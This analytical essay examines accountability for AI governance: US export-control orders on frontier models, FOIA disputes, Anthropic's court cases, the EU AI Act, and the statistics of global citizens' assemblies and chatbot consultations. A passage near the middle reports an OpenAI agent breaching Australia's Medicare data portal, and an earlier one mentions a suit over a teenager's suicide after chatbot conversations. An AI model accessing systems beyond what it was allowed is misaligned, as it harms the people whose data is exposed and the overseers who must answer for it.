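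On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and held back the wider launch pending official approval. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The think tank is critical of the administration, but an official soon gave its argument some support.

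### What the press and Congress could establish

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for some kind of export. Rozenshtein says these letters take effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a rule. Commerce does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, though public restrictions often follow. Using a letter therefore bypassed one of the seven mechanisms completely.

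The press partly made up for this. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, four days after Anthropic received it, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that Commerce had cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, to justify an order covering every foreigner. It also doubted that a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question to a model and gets an answer, since the user never receives the model itself. Rozenshtein, writing the day before the leak, had thought the legal authority at least plausible. But he too noted a difficulty, because the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to this sort of remote access.

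In July, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. When one member asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That answer is hard to reconcile with a framework that is voluntary in any ordinary sense.

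The hearing, about five weeks after the event, brought out facts that had not leaked. It was a budget hearing, and Congress could punish the bureau by refusing its request to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

Individual legislators have much less power. In August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its standards for judging models, which *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, called opaque. The senators asked for an answer within 30 days, MeriTalk reported, but could not compel one. A day later Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sent the Treasury Secretary questions about models that companies had not yet released. Only committees can issue subpoenas.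 In practice their majorities decide whether to do so, and in 2026 the president's party had the majority in both chambers.

Voters had to wait until the congressional elections of 3 November, when nobody who had made the June decision was on the ballot. The Commerce Secretary is appointed, and the constitution bars the president from a third term. A vote also covers every issue at once, so a voter who disliked the order but approved of the government's tax policy could not express both opinions. Elections can make officials cautious, but they are a poor way to correct a mistake that lasts eighteen days.

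In Bovens's terms, outsiders got the information through a leak and the debate through a hearing, but no court or committee imposed any consequence before Commerce itself lifted the order.

### A request for seven pages

Around the start of August, the administration completed the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. Officials told a handful of technology companies that the administration would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies outside that group worried about volunteering for a review they knew little about. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what the public still did not know in October, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

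Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. The act lets anyone, including foreigners, make such a request without giving a reason. When no answer came, the organisation sued four departments and offices on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Within two weeks the government handed over 132 pages, but the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

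The answer to that request came on 30 October, twelve weeks after the first one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records and withheld all 60 pages. The government relied on three exemptions to withhold one of the records, a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". These exemptions cover classified information, matters that other statutes keep secret, and privileged communications within government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite the September agreement.

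The law did force the government to list what it was withholding, so this was not a complete failure. Outsiders now know the framework's title, length and date, and which exemptions they have to overcome. They can ask a judge to read the seven pages in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. The government may find it awkward to argue that a document is an internal communication after describing its contents to selected companies, although classification would be a separate and stronger ground for withholding it. A private body that claims to speak for humanity would usually have no duty even to admit that a document exists.

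### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic's other dispute with the government began over a contract. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Defense Department refused any restrictions. In March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk twice, under two different statutes. The label stops defence contractors from using the company's products on military contracts. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that each statute has its own route to court, so Anthropic had to sue in both San Francisco and Washington.

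In San Francisco, a judge suspended one designation on 26 March, about three weeks after Anthropic received notice, and in August the court ruled that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, Anthropic argued that the Defense Secretary had a duty to try something less intrusive first, and that a dissatisfied department could simply stop buying the product.

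On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two courts were reviewing separate decisions under separate statutes, so their opposite results in the same dispute need not mean the law is arbitrary. Each court also had to explain its ruling publicly. The San Francisco ruling depended on the government's motive, whereas the Washington majority accepted the government's account of the danger. Readers can judge which reasons are better, and a higher court can do the same with binding effect. The dissenting judge's vote is also on the record.

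The Washington ruling shows how far judges may trust the government on security. They have some reason to, because they lack technical staff and cannot easily second-guess a military assessment. But officials can describe almost any decision about frontier AI as a matter of security. Secret evidence makes this worse, because a company could lose without ever learning what the evidence against it was. The Commerce Department's rule *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) bars unauthorised people from seeing classified material that the department gives to a court reviewing an export-control decision.

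People who wanted to challenge the June withdrawal had little time to do so. On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, a legal-technology firm called Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion could not rely on the usual law for challenging agencies, because the 2018 export-control statute exempts decisions made under it. It argued instead that no statute gave Commerce the power to issue the order. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, which left little for a judge to cancel. Rasser proposes a statute under which any emergency order would expire unless the government produced an independently validated finding and a written determination within 30 days. This would put the burden on the government rather than on customers who can afford a lawyer.

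Liability suits usually target a company for harm already done. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, the maker of a chatbot that her 14-year-old son had talked with for months before he killed himself. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Garcia did not need the support of a regulator or a majority of the public to sue. But a settlement sets no precedent, so the next family has to argue its case from the beginning, and lawsuits do little about dangers that have not yet harmed anyone.

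### The European Union's AI Act

European governments regulate frontier models through the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament and ministers from the member states adopted it in 2024. Its authorisation is easy to trace back to voters, since they elect members of the Parliament directly and most ministers are two or three steps from an election.

National authorities enforce the rules for most uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, while the Commission's AI Office enforces those for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the companies behind those models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice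 can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. At least on paper, a company facing a fine in Brussels would learn more about the case against it than Anthropic learned from its letter. The power to fine is only four months old, so there is little evidence of how it works in practice.

The act gives individuals less than it gives companies. Anyone, European or not, who believes that someone has broken it may complain to a national authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the act does not entitle the person to compensation. Someone seriously affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, can demand an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in it. Only companies that build products on a general-purpose model have an express right under the act to complain about it to the AI Office.

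An injured person has to use other laws to seek compensation. The Commission abandoned its plan for a directive on AI liability in 2025, but the EU's revised rules on defective products treat software as a product. They apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Critics object most to how the technical detail is set after the vote. The act states its requirements in general terms, for example that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust, and leaves the detail to standards written by two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, through a joint committee. A company that follows a standard the Commission has accepted is legally presumed to comply with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

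That figure counts who took part and doesn't measure whose wording was adopted. Companies also employ many of the people who know how to test these systems, so some industry presence is unavoidable. Elected institutions keep some control, because the Commission must accept a standard before it has legal effect, and both the Parliament and national governments can object to it. Even so, a campaigning group with two staff can't attend years of technical meetings as a large company can. The objection seems right about industry's influence, but it would be an exaggeration to say that industry writes the law.

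The committee also helped delay the law. Its standards were late, and the Commission gave this as a main reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. In 2026 the Parliament and the governments agreed to move most of those duties from August of that year to December 2027, more than six years after the original proposal. Anthropic's Fable 5 was on the market for three days before the American government intervened, and a legislature that works at the European pace will always be regulating an earlier generation of models.

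### Trust, and the people without a vote

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The share who trusted their own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. In the United States, 44% trusted their government and 47% did not. The survey came before the events of 2026, so it does not measure their effect.

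These figures measure perceived legitimacy, which can differ a lot from real control. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, classes India as an electoral autocracy, a country whose elections don't fully meet democratic standards, while Greeks can freely vote out a government they distrust. India's government disputes such ratings. By V-Dem's count, 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024, so for most of humanity the mechanisms in the table are weaker than described or missing. This gap is serious for AI because many of the leading developers outside the United States are in China, which holds no competitive national elections. An assembly chosen by lot could let Chinese citizens participate in a way their state does not, but it could do little for them if their government kept it out.

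People in democracies face a similar problem when another country makes the decision. In the Pew survey, the median share who trusted the United States to regulate AI was 37%, against 53% for the European Union. Most of those people use American models, but the foreigners among them cannot vote in American elections. The June order made this exclusion unusually plain because it singled out foreigners. A customer in Paris who lost access could not vote against anyone responsible, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners abroad have no rights under the American constitution. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, warns against reading the order as a deliberate attack on Europe, but people can be shut out of a decision even if it was not aimed at them.

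Under the all-affected principle, it is a basic flaw in national democracy that foreigners affected by a decision cannot vote for the officials who make it. Better procedure in Washington would not fix this, because even if Congress held perfect hearings, its members would have no electoral reason to consider people in Paris. Foreigners can still act indirectly by filing an information request, suing if a court accepts their standing, or asking their own government to protest.

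That last route works only if their government knows what has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Australia has free elections, independent courts and an active press, but for about three months its government could not use any of them to respond to the breach because it did not know about it.

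A world body could improve on this, since Australians had so little to begin with. It would need the power to make companies report such incidents promptly, wherever the victims live. Without it, even an assembly that perfectly mirrored the world's population would still have found out in September.

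## Checking whether the members reflect the world's population

No assembly has ever mirrored the world's population perfectly, and a small one's size limits how close it can come even in ideal conditions. If organisers could reach everybody on Earth, draw 100 people at random and persuade all of them to attend, each member would represent about 82 million of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, which is about the population of Germany.

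In an assembly of 100 people drawn at random from the world's population, a group that makes up 1% of humanity would expect one seat but has about a 37% chance of getting none. Each draw has a 99% chance of picking someone outside the group, and 0.99 to the power 100 is about 0.37. Kenya, with some 56 million people, would have no members about half the time. Only groups of around 3% of humanity or more, some 245 million people, have at least a 95% chance of getting a seat. In an assembly of 1,000, the chance that the 1% group gets no seat falls to about one in 23,000.

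Chance also affects how well a random assembly reflects the world's opinions. If half the world holds a view, the share of members who hold it varies from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of members. For 100 members, that is 5 percentage points. About 95% of draws fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the world's share, so the assembly's share will usually be within about 10 points of it. Halving that margin takes four times as many members, and an assembly of 1,000 has a margin of about 3 points.

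These margins matter when an assembly votes. Suppose 55% of humanity would support a proposal after hearing the evidence. In a random assembly of 100 people, supporters would still have a 13% chance of being in the minority. A vote of 52 to 48 is therefore weak evidence of what humanity would decide, while a vote of 80 to 20 is strong evidence, provided the draw was random.

### What quotas repair

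Organisers reduce the role of luck by stratifying, which means dividing the population into groups and drawing a fixed number of members from each. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) gives the example of a panel of 25 with six members aged 18 to 29, eight aged 30 to 44, seven aged 45 to 64 and four aged 65 or over. Quotas are a looser version that can cover several traits at once, with a range for each, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

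Stratifying improves precision only modestly. Suppose 70% of women and 30% of men hold some view, an unusually wide gap. Fixing the assembly at 50 women and 50 men removes the risk of drawing too many women, but the individual women and men are still chosen by chance. The standard deviation falls from 5 points to √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, so the margin of error shrinks only from 9.8 points to 9.0.

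Quotas do far more to correct for unequal willingness to take part. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical response rates to invitations at 2% to 5%. Graduates accept more often than other people, so without a quota for education they would take too many of the seats, and enlarging the panel would not change their share.

A panel can meet its quota for each trait and still misrepresent combinations of traits. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people without having the right number of young women. Organisers can't fix this by setting a quota for every combination. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains that the number of quotas can grow exponentially with the number of traits.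 Two sexes, six age groups and 193 countries make 2,316 combinations, far too many for 100 seats.

Checking whether the members reflect the world's opinions is even harder. Suppose half of humanity wants strict limits on AI, and 4% of those people accept an invitation, compared with 2% of everyone else. If these figures hold in every age group and for both sexes, two-thirds of the volunteers in each group will favour limits. The organisers can then match a panel of 100 exactly to the world's population on age and sex and still seat about 67 supporters of limits and 33 opponents.

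Errors nearly this large do happen. The Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, interviewed 60,000 adults around the 2024 election, chosen to resemble people in census data on traits such as sex and race. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) compared the unweighted sample with the election results. The sample consistently understated Donald Trump's vote share, and the typical error for a state was about 12 points, even among respondents whom records confirmed as voters. Weighting removed most of the error, but the weights used the election result itself. Nobody has held a world vote on AI that could be used to correct an assembly in the same way.

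Organisers can instead set a quota for opinion. *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Mellier and Wilson, 2023) reports that the Global Assembly of 2021 balanced its members by their views on climate change as well as by age, gender and education. This addresses the right problem, but organisers need a reliable survey of world opinion to set the quota, and that survey may suffer from the same bias. Volunteers can also misstate their views to improve their chances of selection.

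### Exact quotas or equal chances

Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. If 150 of 200 volunteers are graduates and a panel of 40 must be half graduates, each graduate has a 13% chance (20 in 150) and each non-graduate has a 40% chance (20 in 50). Without the quota, everyone would have a 20% chance. This matters because many theorists regard an equal chance of serving as the main democratic attraction of a lottery.

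Some inequality is therefore unavoidable. But when organisers set several quotas at once, many different panels usually satisfy them, and the software that picks among those panels can make the inequality much worse than necessary. Older programs chose members one at a time, using a rule of thumb to avoid breaking a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues tested one of these programs on ten real pools, and in nine it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats. The average chance was 6.4%, but the unluckiest volunteer had at most 0.03%. The people with the lowest chances tended to have several over-represented traits.

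Flanigan and colleagues designed a replacement, called LEXIMIN, that draws a whole panel at once. It builds a list of panels that satisfy the quotas and sets the probability of drawing each one, so that the volunteer least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on. In the pool of 1,727, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. The method also makes the draw easy to check. For a panel in Michigan, organisers converted the probabilities into 1,000 numbered panels and picked one live with lottery machines. Each volunteer could see how many of those panels included them.

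Later work found that volunteers can manipulate LEXIMIN. They report their own traits, and in a large enough pool, a group that lies about them can raise its chances of selection almost to certainty. A world assembly would be especially exposed because many countries have no reliable register to check the answers against. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) offers an algorithm that also limits the highest chances, though this sometimes slightly reduces the lowest.

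LEXIMIN's other weakness is that its list contains only a tiny fraction of the valid panels. De Azevedo and Gölz took 86 real lotteries, hid one set of quotas at a time, such as those for age, and checked how often each algorithm met the hidden quotas by chance. LEXIMIN sometimes had no chance of meeting them. Their own algorithm gives every valid panel the same chance, as if organisers kept drawing random groups until one met the quotas. It did better on the hidden quotas but spread individual chances less evenly than LEXIMIN. Its Gini coefficient, where 0 means that everyone has the same chance, averaged 0.48, against 0.44 for LEXIMIN and 0.51 for the older program. A second version aims to match LEXIMIN's individual chances while keeping the wider choice of panels, but it finished in time on only 48 of the 86 lotteries.

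The hidden quotas seem the more important test for a world assembly, because organisers can set quotas for only a few of the traits that divide humanity. Whichever algorithm they choose, it selects only from volunteers, so the 95% or more who usually ignore the invitation have no chance of being chosen. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* proposes a method for equalising chances across the whole population, but its assumptions don't fit how organisers currently recruit.

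### What 900 million answers are worth

Adding volunteers does not make a sample representative if people's willingness to answer is correlated with their opinions. This is a problem for consultations through chatbots, which supporters favor mainly because they can reach so many people. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore wants AI companies to use that kind of reach for a worldwide consultation, but she concedes that input from an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy.

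The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much self-selection costs. According to Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the error in any survey average is the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answers, σ measures how much opinion varies, and ρ is the correlation between answering and holding the opinion. This correlation is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to answer. The formula is exact as long as people answer truthfully.

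A random sample of m people has an average squared error of about σ²/m. Setting that equal to the square of Meng's error and solving for m gives the effective sample size, the number of random respondents who would do as well:

effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Suppose 900 million chatbot users answer a question, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. The fraction who answer, f, is 0.11, so f / (1 − f) is about 0.123. If ρ is 0.05, dividing 0.123 by ρ² gives about 49, which means the 900 million answers estimate world opinion about as accurately as a random sample of 49 people would. If ρ is 0.005, the equivalent random sample is about 4,900 people.

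If half of humanity holds the view, even a correlation of 0.05 would make the consultation report 57% support. At that correlation, 12.5% of the people who hold the view respond, compared with 9.4% of those who don't. A correlation of 0.005 requires much closer response rates, 11.1% compared with 10.8%.

The smaller figure is too generous for a chatbot consultation, although Meng found a correlation of about that size for Trump voters in a 2016 election survey. He calculated that with such a correlation, answers from 2.3 million Americans would be worth about 400 random ones. But the same correlation requires the two sides of a question to be more alike in their willingness to take part when more people answer. If 1% of people answer an evenly split question, as in Meng's example, a correlation of 0.005 means that one side is about 10% more likely to answer than the other. If 11% answer,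 the difference is only about 3%. A consultation of 900 million people with a 12-point error, like the one Chooi found for Trump, would have a correlation of about 0.08 and be worth about 17 random respondents. People who use a chatbot every week probably think better of AI than people who avoid it, so we should expect a large correlation on questions about AI.

Let ρ be the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer. If ρ were 0.05, even answers from half of humanity would be no more accurate than answers from a random sample of 400 people. The organisers can't calculate ρ from the answers they collect, because they have none from the people who didn't respond, so they need an outside benchmark to estimate it.

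Covid-19 vaccination provided such a benchmark, since governments counted the doses. In March 2021, a very large survey of Facebook users overestimated vaccine uptake in American states by 16 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey overestimated it by 9, according to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). In India, the Facebook survey had a typical weekly sample of 25,000 adults and was off by 37 points on average, while a conventionally designed survey of about 2,700 was off by 14, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*.

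*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the American findings, objects that the Facebook survey was meant to detect trends quickly and that Meng's correlation doesn't measure how well it did so. This objection holds if the bias is constant, because it then cancels out when one month is compared with the next, but the survey's errors for people aged 18 to 64 grew over time. A chatbot consultation is easier to defend than the survey when it collects arguments and worries that nobody had thought of, because it doesn't need a random sample for that, as it would to support a headline such as "70% of humanity wants".

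### A score for resemblance

*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) provides a way to check claims of global representativeness. It compares each group's share of a sample with that group's share of the world's population. The score is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences. If 60% of people live in Asia but only 40% of a sample does, the differences are 20 points for Asia and 20 for everywhere else. Half their sum is 20 points, or 0.20, so the score is 0.80. This means a fifth of the sample would have to be replaced with people from Asia to match the world's population.

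Their main test case is Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI that questions roughly 1,000 people in each round. Over seven rounds the survey averaged 0.99 on gender, 0.83 on continent and 0.60 on country. The scores fall further when the index combines traits, as the table shows. Hadfield works for the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs the survey, so the low scores do not come from a rival. The table also includes the World Values Survey, a much larger academic survey, and the best scores that samples of 1,000 and 100 people could achieve.

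| Traits combined | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey | Best with 1,000 people | Best with 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and religion | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

A survey can therefore truthfully claim an almost perfect gender balance even if most of its respondents would have to be replaced with people from other groups to match the world's population by country, gender and age together. Raw scores can also mislead. Hadfield and Konya call any score below 0.4 poor, but the last column shows that even an ideally chosen assembly of 100 would score only 0.43 on country, gender and age. Dividing a survey's score by the best possible score for its size is fairer, and Global Dialogues achieves about 43% of its maximum.

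The World Values Survey scores lower than Global Dialogues because each round covers only about 40 countries, compared with about 59. But it surveys nearly 58,000 people, so it has many respondents in the countries it covers. Hadfield and Konya estimate that, after reweighting by country, gender and age, a typical round is equivalent to a random sample of 5,695 people, compared with 189 for Global Dialogues.

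Those figures are somewhat optimistic because they use an older kind of effective sample size, which counts only the precision lost through reweighting. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that this measure leaves out the bias that Meng's ρ captures. A survey could score 1.00 on every trait in the table even if most of its respondents were people who like AI.

### Countries as voters

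The index can also be used to score the United Nations General Assembly, if each country's vote counts as a seat. By the UN's population estimates for 2024, the 36 most populous members have about 81% of the people and 19% of the votes. Matching the world's population would mean moving 62% of the votes to them, so the General Assembly scores about 0.38 on country, well below Global Dialogues' 0.60.

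In the UN General Assembly, India has one vote for about 1.45 billion people and Tuvalu has one for about 10,000, so a Tuvaluan's share of a vote is about 145,000 times as large as an Indian's. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, which means 129 of the 193 members if all of them vote. The 129 smallest members have about 710 million people between them, so states with less than 9% of the world's population could in principle pass a decision on an important question against the votes of all the others. The 65 smallest, with about 1%, could block one.

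Such coalitions are unlikely, because small states disagree with one another as much as large ones do. But the calculation shows that a two-thirds vote proves little about world opinion when nobody reports which states cast it. Any claim that such a vote represents humanity should include the total population on each side.

Weighting each state's vote by population is the obvious correction, but it would give the seven largest states a majority on their own. In 1946, with the General Assembly in mind, Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise: weight each vote by the square root of the state's population, so that every citizen has the same chance of affecting the final result. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (Kurth, 2007) sets out the reasoning.

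Suppose a country's citizens decide by majority how their government votes in the assembly, and each citizen votes by tossing a coin. In a country of five voters, one person's vote changes the result only if the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways they can vote, or 37.5% of the time. As the number of voters N grows, this chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so each voter in a country with four times as many voters has half the chance. To offset this and give citizens of large and small countries equal influence, a country's power in the assembly should grow in proportion to √N.

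The table gives approximate shares of all votes in the General Assembly under the three rules.

| Rule | India | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Square root of population | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.01% |
| Population | 18% | 4% | 0.0001% |

A country's power can differ from its share of the votes. A country with 51% of the votes would win every simple-majority vote, so designers also have to choose the winning threshold carefully. Poland proposed a system of this kind for the Council of the European Union in 2007. The Union instead adopted a double majority, which requires the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. Under a similar rule at world level, neither the 129 smallest states nor the seven largest could pass a decision on their own.

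The weak point of Penrose's rule is its assumption that people vote as if tossing coins. If 1.45 billion Indians voted that way, the typical gap between the two sides would be about 30,000 votes. Real national votes are rarely so close, because people in the same country share news, parties and religions. Kirsch shows in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* that a state's fair weight is proportional to the typical gap between the two sides among its citizens. If a shared outlook is equally strong in large and small countries, that gap grows in proportion to population, and so should the weight. If the shared outlook weakens as countries get larger, the fair weight lies somewhere between the square root of the population and the full population. Defenders of Penrose answer that voting rules shouldn't depend on how people have voted in the past, which is reasonable for a constitution but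 doesn't make the coin-tossing model more accurate.

Both calculations also assume that each government votes as most of its citizens wish, which Kirsch admits may be "a little naive in practice". The assumption is even less realistic for the large part of humanity that lives under autocracy. Giving China 17% of the votes instead of 0.5% would greatly increase its government's power, but Chinese citizens would have no more say over how it voted.

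## Checking citizens' assemblies: what they have done and whom they answer to

An assembly chosen by lot can give Chinese citizens seats without giving their government any votes. The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change did this. Of its 100 seats, 18 went to people in China, 18 to people in India and five to people in the United States. The program that picked the locations limited how many could be in large countries, and the 100 locations were spread across 49 countries. None were in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, which are among the places that climate change threatens most.

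The local host organisations near each point put forward a total of 675 people, and a second draw selected 100 of them. Curato and colleagues compared the 100 with the organisers' targets.

| Trait | Target | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Aged 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Left school at 20 or later | 16% | 21% |
| Do not think climate change is a global crisis | 33.1% | 32% |

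The match is close, except that well-educated people are overrepresented. Ninety-eight members then took part in 68 hours of online sessions, according to the Global Assembly's facilitation guide.

### Recruiting among friends

The recruitment rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, so that hosts could not sign up their friends. Ideally, hosts would knock on doors, but lockdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic often ruled this out. A host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street, and hosts under authoritarian governments found it hard to invite random people to a political event. Several hosts turned to people they already knew. Members told the evaluators that they had met their hosts at language courses or through work in civil society organisations, and some described their hosts as friends.

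So in these places the final draw was random, but only among the host's acquaintances. Curato and colleagues do not say how often this happened. They suggest, sympathetically, that a lottery among strangers is impossible in a close-knit community where everyone knows everyone. That explains why hosts broke the rule, but it still affected the sample, because people who know a civic organisation well enough to get a call from it probably share more of its outlook than their neighbours do.

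Recruiters also took shortcuts in easier conditions. In early 2018 Ireland's national Citizens' Assembly discovered that a polling company's recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts, and it removed all seven. It could do so because it had an official secretariat and a contractor to hold responsible, whereas the Global Assembly depended on volunteers and partner groups in dozens of countries and had little time to check their work.

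### Views that nobody voiced

About a third of the members had said that climate change was not a global crisis, yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. The recruitment question may partly explain this. A person can accept that the climate is changing without calling it a global crisis, and many members told interviewers that they had known too little about the subject to judge. Politeness was probably another reason. One member from Southeast Asia wanted to mention a Chinese-owned coal power plant on the island where they lived, but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member in their group.

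The assembly also hardly discussed degrowth, the idea that rich economies should shrink to protect the environment, and members said much less about adapting to climate change than about cutting emissions. A committee of nine experts had advised on the assembly's question, reading material and choice of speakers. It decided to concentrate on what governments could do within five years, so it replaced degrowth with "reducing overconsumption". Five of the nine were also among the 18 experts who gave evidence.

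Curato and colleagues conjecture that the committee's choices shaped the discussion, because ideas that were rare in its meetings were also rare among the members. Degrowth is weak evidence for this, since the idea circulates mainly among academics and activists, and a random group might never have raised it. The neglect of adaptation is stronger evidence. Many members had lived through floods, droughts or forest fires, so they would probably have talked about coping with the next one if they had set the agenda.

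Members also had little opportunity to challenge the experts. They watched recorded talks and could question two specialists in one plenary session. Many described the assembly as a classroom, with the facilitator as teacher, and a member from central Africa said they trusted only the experts and facilitators. One of the assembly's main recommendations was to make ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime. The groups the evaluators observed justified this by appealing to fairness and did not look closely at whether it would work.

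Translation also filtered what members contributed to the final text. English was the common language, and 64% of the members needed a translator. Some translators reduced a long personal story to a sentence. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that a man translating for a Hindi-speaking woman was giving opinions she had not expressed. Some facilitators did not know how members' remarks would feed into the declaration. Members had the final say, approving the declaration by majority vote, but a vote on a finished text is a weak check on what it leaves out.

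### Nobody to complain to

The ten-person Central Circle made the main decisions. Six of the ten were based in Europe, while about 85% of the assembly's members came from poorer countries. Regional coordinators, who ranked below the Central Circle, recruited and supported the hosts but had no say in high-level decisions. A host from Western Asia told the evaluators "I don't know who's in charge" after a long wait for money owed to a member.

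Every member was due $600. Curato and colleagues recorded isolated cases of members who never received it, or whose hosts kept money meant for their expenses. No independent board existed to hear such complaints. The sums are small, but the cases are a fair test of accountability because even the assembly's own members had nowhere to take a grievance. Outsiders who objected to the declaration had even less recourse.

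### The reception in Glasgow

The members presented their declaration on 1 November 2021 at COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. Several powerful people, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the conference's president, Alok Sharma, praised the idea of the assembly, but this did not commit them to anything in the declaration. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed the assembly's recommendations.

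This was partly because governments had negotiated their positions well before the opening day. The organisers also knew much more about running assemblies than about climate diplomacy. But the main cause was their decision not to seek formal endorsement from the UN climate body, because they feared that powerful institutions would take the assembly over. For similar reasons, they decided not to steer members towards coal, although they expected it to be a prominent issue in Glasgow. National assemblies usually have a mandate from a politician or a parliament, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes. The Global Assembly had none, which made it independent but also meant that no institution had to respond to its members. The assembly falls short of even the first level on Ovadya and colleagues' ladder of powers, where an organisation asks for advice.

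At the start, about 70% of members expected the assembly to make at least a considerable difference, but after the conference just over 50% did. The organisers later admitted that they had raised expectations too high. Most members still valued the experience, and some became climate campaigners at home.

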